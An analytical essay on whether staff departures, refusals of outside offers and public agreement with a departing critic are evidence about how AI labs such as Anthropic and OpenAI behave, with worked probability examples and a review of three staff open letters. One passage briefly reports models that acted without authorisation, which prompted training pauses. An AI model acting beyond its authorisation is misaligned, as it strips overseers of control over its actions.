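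When a researcher refuses an offer from Meta, that is strong evidence that they value something at Anthropic more than the money. It is less clear that what they value is good conduct. Suppose 60% of the researchers Meta approached would refuse if Anthropic behaved well, and only 20% would refuse if it behaved badly in ways they could see. A refusal would then be three times as likely if Anthropic behaved well, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. If the bad conduct was hidden from them, 60% would refuse in either case, so the ratio would be 1 and a refusal would not be evidence of good conduct.

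Many believers would also tolerate some misconduct they could see. A researcher may think the world is safer with a cautious lab at the forefront of AI, and that Anthropic, despite its faults, is the most cautious one available. She might turn down Meta even after watching Anthropic break a promise, because moving would mean giving up on helping a cautious lab stay at the forefront. If 50% of researchers would still refuse after seeing such misconduct, the ratio falls to 1.2.

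Meta's offers tested whether researchers cared more about money or about their work at Anthropic. An offer from a lab with a similar mission would be a better test of Anthropic's conduct, because a researcher who distrusted Anthropic could accept it without abandoning her beliefs. If members of Anthropic's safety team regularly turned down well-paid safety jobs elsewhere, that would be better evidence that they trusted the lab itself.

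### When the fear of departures restrains a lab

Staff can also influence a lab's conduct without leaving. The New Yorker's account suggests that OpenAI dropped its "countries plan" for raising money because employees talked about quitting. If so, their willingness to leave improved the lab's conduct, but a count of resignations would not show it.

When the risk of losing employees restrains a lab, a low departure rate goes with good conduct because the lab avoids doing things that would make people leave. What Hirschman called exit and voice reinforce each other in this case. Managers listen to an objection partly because they expect to lose the person making it if they don't.

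How much the threat of resignations restrains a lab depends on how many people would leave. Suppose executives are considering a reckless plan that would earn the lab $50 million, and each researcher who quits over it would cost $10 million in delays and recruitment. If they expect ten researchers to quit, the departures would cost $100 million, so they drop the plan. If unvested equity would keep eight of those ten from leaving, the departures would cost only $20 million, so they go ahead.

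An outsider would see no departures in the first case and two in the second. At a lab with 300 researchers, two departures are less than 1% of the research staff, far too few to stand out from normal turnover. Yet the lab behaved well in only one of these cases. Equity and other barriers to leaving therefore make a low departure rate hard to interpret, and they also remove one of the lab's reasons to behave well.

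Rapid hiring may weaken the restraint further. An ordinary resignation matters less to a lab that recruits 22 people for each one it loses than to a lab that recruits two. Losing one of the few researchers who are hard to replace would still matter, so managers may pay close attention to what those researchers want and much less to what everyone else wants.

Employees do not always demand what outsiders would want them to. In November 2023, fear of mass departures pushed OpenAI's board to bring back a chief executive whom the directors no longer trusted to be candid with them. The employees who had objected to the fundraising plan used the same kind of pressure to stop something they thought was wrong. Whether that pressure makes a lab safer depends on what its employees know and what they object to.

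Interviews with former employees about abandoned plans would reveal this restraint better than turnover figures. Interviewers could ask what the lab had considered doing, who objected and whether managers changed course because they expected people to leave. Such accounts are rare, since few labs want to publicise a plan that their staff found intolerable. The public learned of OpenAI's plan only years later.

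## What does it mean when staff stay but agree with the critics?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, several colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said and kept their jobs. Outsiders can learn far more from what those colleagues wrote than from the fact that they stayed.

### What Coxon alleged

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced his resignation on X, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

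*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no competitor would be as responsible. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes another charge, that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private.

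Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call either lab's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the labs were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. According to CTech, he suggested that the solution might have to include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

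The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had little reason to invent the first statement, because it weakens his own case. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months and did not work on safety. Suppose someone in his position would have a 20% chance of noticing if the lab were cutting corners. An outsider who was 50% confident that it wasn't would then become only 56% confident after learning that he had seen none. With an 80% chance of noticing, that confidence would rise to 83%.

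His complaint about Anthropic is therefore mainly about its strategy of building dangerous technology before someone worse does. That strategy is public, so outsiders can judge it without his help. But the claim that executives speak differently in private concerns the lab's honesty, and only insiders can confirm it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity soon, makes a similar distinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepts that Coxon can probably describe what people at the two labs commonly think, but considers some of Coxon's other claims speculative or outside Coxon's expertise.

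### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He replied within hours that Coxon was "correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

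Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. According to Nolan, Marks added that researchers had no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

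Amodei joined them on 13 September. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), quotes him telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Agreement with Coxon was stronger on some points than on others.

| Coxon's claim | Response from people who stayed at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| AI developers believe their technology could kill everyone | Hubinger and Marks agreed |
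| Leaders express more fear in private than in public | Marks said senior staff were more concerned, which partly supports it |
| Labs keep going because they distrust their competitors | Marks agreed, and added commercial pressure |
| Anthropic is not acting responsibly | Hubinger said that it was "trying its best" |
| The solution may require a temporary ban on improving models | Amodei favoured a slower pace but not a halt |

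Hubinger's "correct here" probably refers only to Coxon's claim about what AI developers think, since his phrase "earnestly believe" repeats the wording of that post. The charge that both companies are irresponsible was in a different post, so it would be a mistake to read his reply as a senior employee admitting that Anthropic behaves irresponsibly.

"Trying its best" does not really answer the charge of irresponsibility either. Coxon could agree that Anthropic's staff were working as hard as they could on safety and still think the responsible choice was to stop racing.

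### Why admissions count for more than praise

A statement against interest is one that could harm the speaker or the speaker's employer. American courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. They make an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

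The exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), where a man caught with cocaine in his car had admitted his own part and named someone else as the owner. The Court reasoned that people often mix truth with falsehood to make the falsehood more convincing.

The same rule applies to Hubinger's post. His admission that Anthropic had no plan reflects badly on his employer and on the work he leads, so it deserves considerable weight. His belief that the company was trying its best is ordinary praise from an employee, and appearing next to an admission doesn't make it stronger evidence.

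Suppose, using invented percentages, that an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic has an adequate plan for controlling superintelligence. If it had one, there might be a 1% chance that its alignment lead would publicly say it didn't. If it didn't, there might be a 10% chance that he would admit it. His admission raises the outsider's confidence that there is no adequate plan from 50% to 91%. Suppose also that 95% of people in his job would say the company was trying its best if it was, and 80% would say so if it wasn't. His praise then raises the outsider's confidence that the company is trying its best from 50% to only 54%.

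Hubinger's estimate is a less clear case. A high estimate of extinction risk is bad publicity for an AI company, but it makes an alignment researcher's job seem more important. The figure wasn't new information either. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. So Hubinger's figure doesn't suggest that he had seen something frightening inside Anthropic that outsiders didn't know about.

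An admission can also apply to other labs. No developer is known to have an adequate plan for superintelligence, so the lack of one does not distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it does make it harder for all of them to defend their decision to keep building.

### Could the candour be marketing?

Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading labs, as Huamani (2026) notes, so frank talk about danger might help its business. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Global News, asked what technology leaders had to gain from such warnings. Critics answer, according to Axios, that the warnings make the products seem powerful, raise valuations and invite regulation that would favour the dominant companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports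 that many people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" a few weeks before Anthropic went public.

The marketing theory explains some parts of his post better than others. A lab that sells itself on caution benefits when people believe that AI is powerful and dangerous and that the lab takes the danger seriously. But it gains nothing when customers and investors hear that it isn't clearly on track to solve the problem. A marketing department would presumably have ended with reassurance, as Anthropic's official statement did. According to paddo, the company told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

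The timing also fits the theory badly. Coxon chose the date, and he gave up his unvested Anthropic equity by leaving. Companies about to list their shares usually want staff to say little in public, because securities rules restrict promotion before an offering. The reaction was not obviously good for business either. The writer Cal Newport was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by the resignation, as his headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, made clear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the labs as "in full panic" about public opinion even before the Anthropic researchers spoke.

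Anthropic's listing does not settle the matter. In November, investors valued the company at less than the $2 trillion Axios had mentioned as possible in September, but too many things affect a share price to attribute the difference to one week of bad publicity.

Anthropic might still have gained from the posts without planning them. If so, outsiders should largely ignore the parts that make the company look serious and concerned, since those would have appeared whether or not it was. The admission that the company has no plan still counts as evidence.

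We can infer little from the size of the audience. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. paddo thinks the replies from current staff made the difference. Lichtenberg points instead to growing public hostility to data centres, and to cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. On either explanation, the view counts don't measure how credible Coxon was compared with Leike.

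### What Anthropic's tolerance reveals

Whether or not Hubinger and Marks were right, they also gave outsiders some evidence about how Anthropic treats staff who speak up. People who expect punishment rarely embarrass their employer under their own names shortly before a share sale.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that senior staff would back a departing critic at a lab that tolerates dissent, and a 5% chance at one that punishes it. Seeing them do so would raise an outsider's confidence that the lab is tolerant from 50% to 91%. But these staff had good reason to think this opinion was safe to voice, because Amodei had told Axios the year before that he saw a 25% chance of a very bad outcome, and in July he had signed a letter about slowing AI development. If that raised the chance of staff speaking up at an intolerant lab from 5% to 35%, the outsider's confidence would rise only to 59%.

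A company that lets its staff sign general warnings may not tolerate detailed ones, so a better test is whether employees can criticise a specific decision that their managers want to defend. OpenAI's staff could freely sign the same July letter, yet the company dismissed three safety researchers a few months later in a dispute over sensitive information.

Anthropic's agreement with Joe Carlsmith shows what one lab allows an employee to publish. Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he can publish freely on most subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He needs the company's approval for writing that is specifically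 about his work there.

These terms are fairly generous. Carlsmith showed his essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and it still warns that the company has "a serious chance" of causing or playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment. But he can freely discuss only subjects that outsiders can already study, and he needs approval to write about work he knows of only as an employee. Even a completely candid essay under those rules may reveal little new about the lab's conduct.

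Agreement from a lab's leaders can also blur a criticism. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes an interview in which Amodei insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that account almost immediately. So8res is the pen name of Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the labs, but Coxon's own posts, which named both companies, support Soares. Amodei could agree with Coxon about the danger while deflecting the accusation against his own company.

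### The case for staying

Carlsmith's essay also gives an unusually full argument for working at a lab one considers dangerous. He argues that leading labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, publishing credible evidence of it and supporting sensible regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He weighs this against the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race and speeding up AI development, and concludes that the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

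He does not think the decision to work there depends entirely on this conclusion. An employee can do good at an organisation that does harm overall. He knows people concerned about safety who work at institutions he rates well below Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. He names Hubinger as someone doing valuable safety work at Anthropic.

Carlsmith nevertheless does not believe that any company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and he thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let Anthropic or its competitors try. In his view, the only viable excuse for trying is that someone else will do it anyway. He also writes that he does not endorse all of Anthropic's past behaviour and will not feel obliged to defend it.

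His choice is a limited endorsement of Anthropic. He would be less comfortable at some of its competitors, because he thinks better of Anthropic's attitude to safety. Outsiders know the limits of that endorsement only because he published an essay explaining what he disagrees with, which most employees who stay do not do.

### Better than the alternatives is not the same as good

The argument that less careful people would otherwise do the work is a comparison, so it can be correct even if the lab behaves badly, as long as its competitors would behave worse. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 22% if Anthropic closes and 20% if it carries on. Someone who accepts those figures has a strong reason to keep Anthropic going, because a two-point reduction in such a risk is very large. Yet the lab would still be taking part in something with a one-in-five chance of disaster.

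Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". If an employee stays because she believes her lab is better than the alternatives, her staying is not evidence that the lab is doing enough.

The same comparison applies to a single job. If a safety researcher resigns, the lab will probably fill her post, perhaps with someone who objects less. She may therefore stay however badly the lab behaves. She might even have more reason to stay at a bad lab. If she can catch a tenth of a lab's safety errors, she prevents one a year at a lab that makes ten and five a year at a lab that makes fifty. Careful people who reason like this will cluster at the labs where they think they are most needed, so their presence could be a slightly bad sign about a lab.

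Staff at competing labs can also hold the belief at the same time, each group staying because it considers the other lab reckless. At least one group must be wrong about which lab is more careful, but outsiders would see sincere and loyal employees at both. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

Staying to influence the lab is more informative, because it only makes sense if managers listen. A researcher who is still there for this reason after several years presumably thinks she has changed something. Outsiders can partly check whether she has by asking for examples. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to the July letter from staff, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. This is weak evidence of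 the letter's influence, though, because the incidents alone may have been enough to prompt the pauses. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 28 August OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model.

Employees could make their staying more informative by stating in advance what would make them leave. If a researcher announces that she will resign if her lab releases a model without completing its safety tests, her staying is evidence that she knows of no such release. Carlsmith partly does this. He writes that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if Anthropic kept him from writing publicly as much as he wants, and that he would leave if he concluded that working there was a mistake. Outsiders can check only the first condition, by watching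 what he publishes.

### The call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, reached the opposite conclusion. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work (Bengio 2026, in *Bengio*). He admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings. He calls this "motivated reasoning", which he describes as believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time, until ChatGPT appeared and he could no longer keep this up.

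His confession goes against his own interest, since it concerns his judgement and his life's work, so there is little reason to doubt it. It also weakens the case for trusting people who stay. A researcher who loves her job, likes her colleagues and owns valuable equity will be strongly drawn to the argument that she does more good inside the lab, and she may not be able to tell whether she accepts it because it is sound.

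Carlsmith had considered this danger before he joined Anthropic. He had already published his main views on AI, so readers can check whether they drift, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company. He also meant to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see his equity lose its value. These precautions are sensible, but he acknowledges that some risk remains. He would not promise to resist every shift towards the company's view, because some shifts might be justified.

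The other reply to Bengio is that a conclusion reached through motivated reasoning can still be true. Bengio was a university professor when he deceived himself, so leaving a company does not fully prevent self-deception. Critics outside the labs also have reputations and careers that depend on their being right. A researcher's reasons need checking wherever she works, but equity makes the problem worse for lab employees.

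People also disagree about which work matters most. Those who want governments to restrain or halt AI development often prefer to push for this from outside the labs, because the labs have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but thinks someone must also learn how to make advanced systems safe, since the purpose of a pause is to allow time for that work. He adds that labs can support restraint from within, for example by publishing evidence of danger. Soares answers that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence because others would do it worse has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that make this necessary. An employee who stays and says nothing would not meet that responsibility.

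If many people followed Bengio's advice at once, the claim that someone less careful would take the job might be less persuasive. A lab that can replace one alignment researcher in a few weeks would struggle to replace fifty, and governments would find it hard to ignore so many people leaving together. If only a few left each year, the lab would fill their posts and outsiders would lose some of their best sources. For example, Hubinger's admission that the plan was missing was powerful because he still led the team responsible for it.

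Staff who agree with the critics can stay and still speak up. Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". On three occasions in recent years, many staff have called for change together without resigning.

### Three letters from current staff

Staff can speak collectively in different ways while they remain employed. Three collective letters differ most in what signers risked and whether the labs' leaders approved.

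| Letter | Signatories | Main request | Position of the labs' leaders | Risk of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn* (June 2024) | 13, six of them anonymous | Labs should let staff raise concerns publicly | No lab's leaders signed | High |
| *We Will Not Be Divided* (February 2026) | Hundreds, some of them anonymous | Google and OpenAI should refuse certain military uses | Some public sympathy for the aim | Moderate |
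| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | More than 1,300 | The US government should help to develop ways of slowing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Amodei signed | Low |

*A Right to Warn* was the riskiest because its signatories accused the labs of silencing their staff. The Hill reported that, according to the signatories, confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They asked labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, and to support "a culture of open criticism". They also asked for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

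Everyone who signed the letter by name had already left their company except Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who explained that he had no particular complaint about his present or former employers. The current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which is evidence that they expected trouble. The letter has too few signatures to show how many colleagues agreed, but those who signed had strong reasons not to do so lightly.

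The letter *We Will Not Be Divided* followed a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In it, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse the same demands. Signing carried some risk because it put pressure on managers over government contracts that might be worth a great deal. But the letter was a request rather than an accusation, and the organisers let people withhold their names from the public.

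Altman also said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits, which made signing safer at OpenAI. The company soon reached its own agreement with the department and said the agreement preserved both limits. The letter is good evidence that many employees would object to these two uses, but not of whether they approved of their labs' conduct in general, which they had no need to mention.

*Pacing the Frontier* was the safest letter to sign and drew by far the most signatures. It had 1,134 on its first day, 28 July (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included several of Anthropic's co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For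 Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

An employee whose chief executive has signed a letter risks almost nothing by signing it too, and might even please her managers. The request was also mild. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, so a lab could endorse the letter and continue training larger models.

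Mowshowitz considered it the most important open letter in years and was encouraged that it could attract so much support. The letter shows that concern about the speed of AI development is common among lab employees, including senior ones. But an employee could sign it as easily at a lab that broke its safety commitments as at one that kept them, so the 1,324 signatures are almost no evidence about any lab's conduct.
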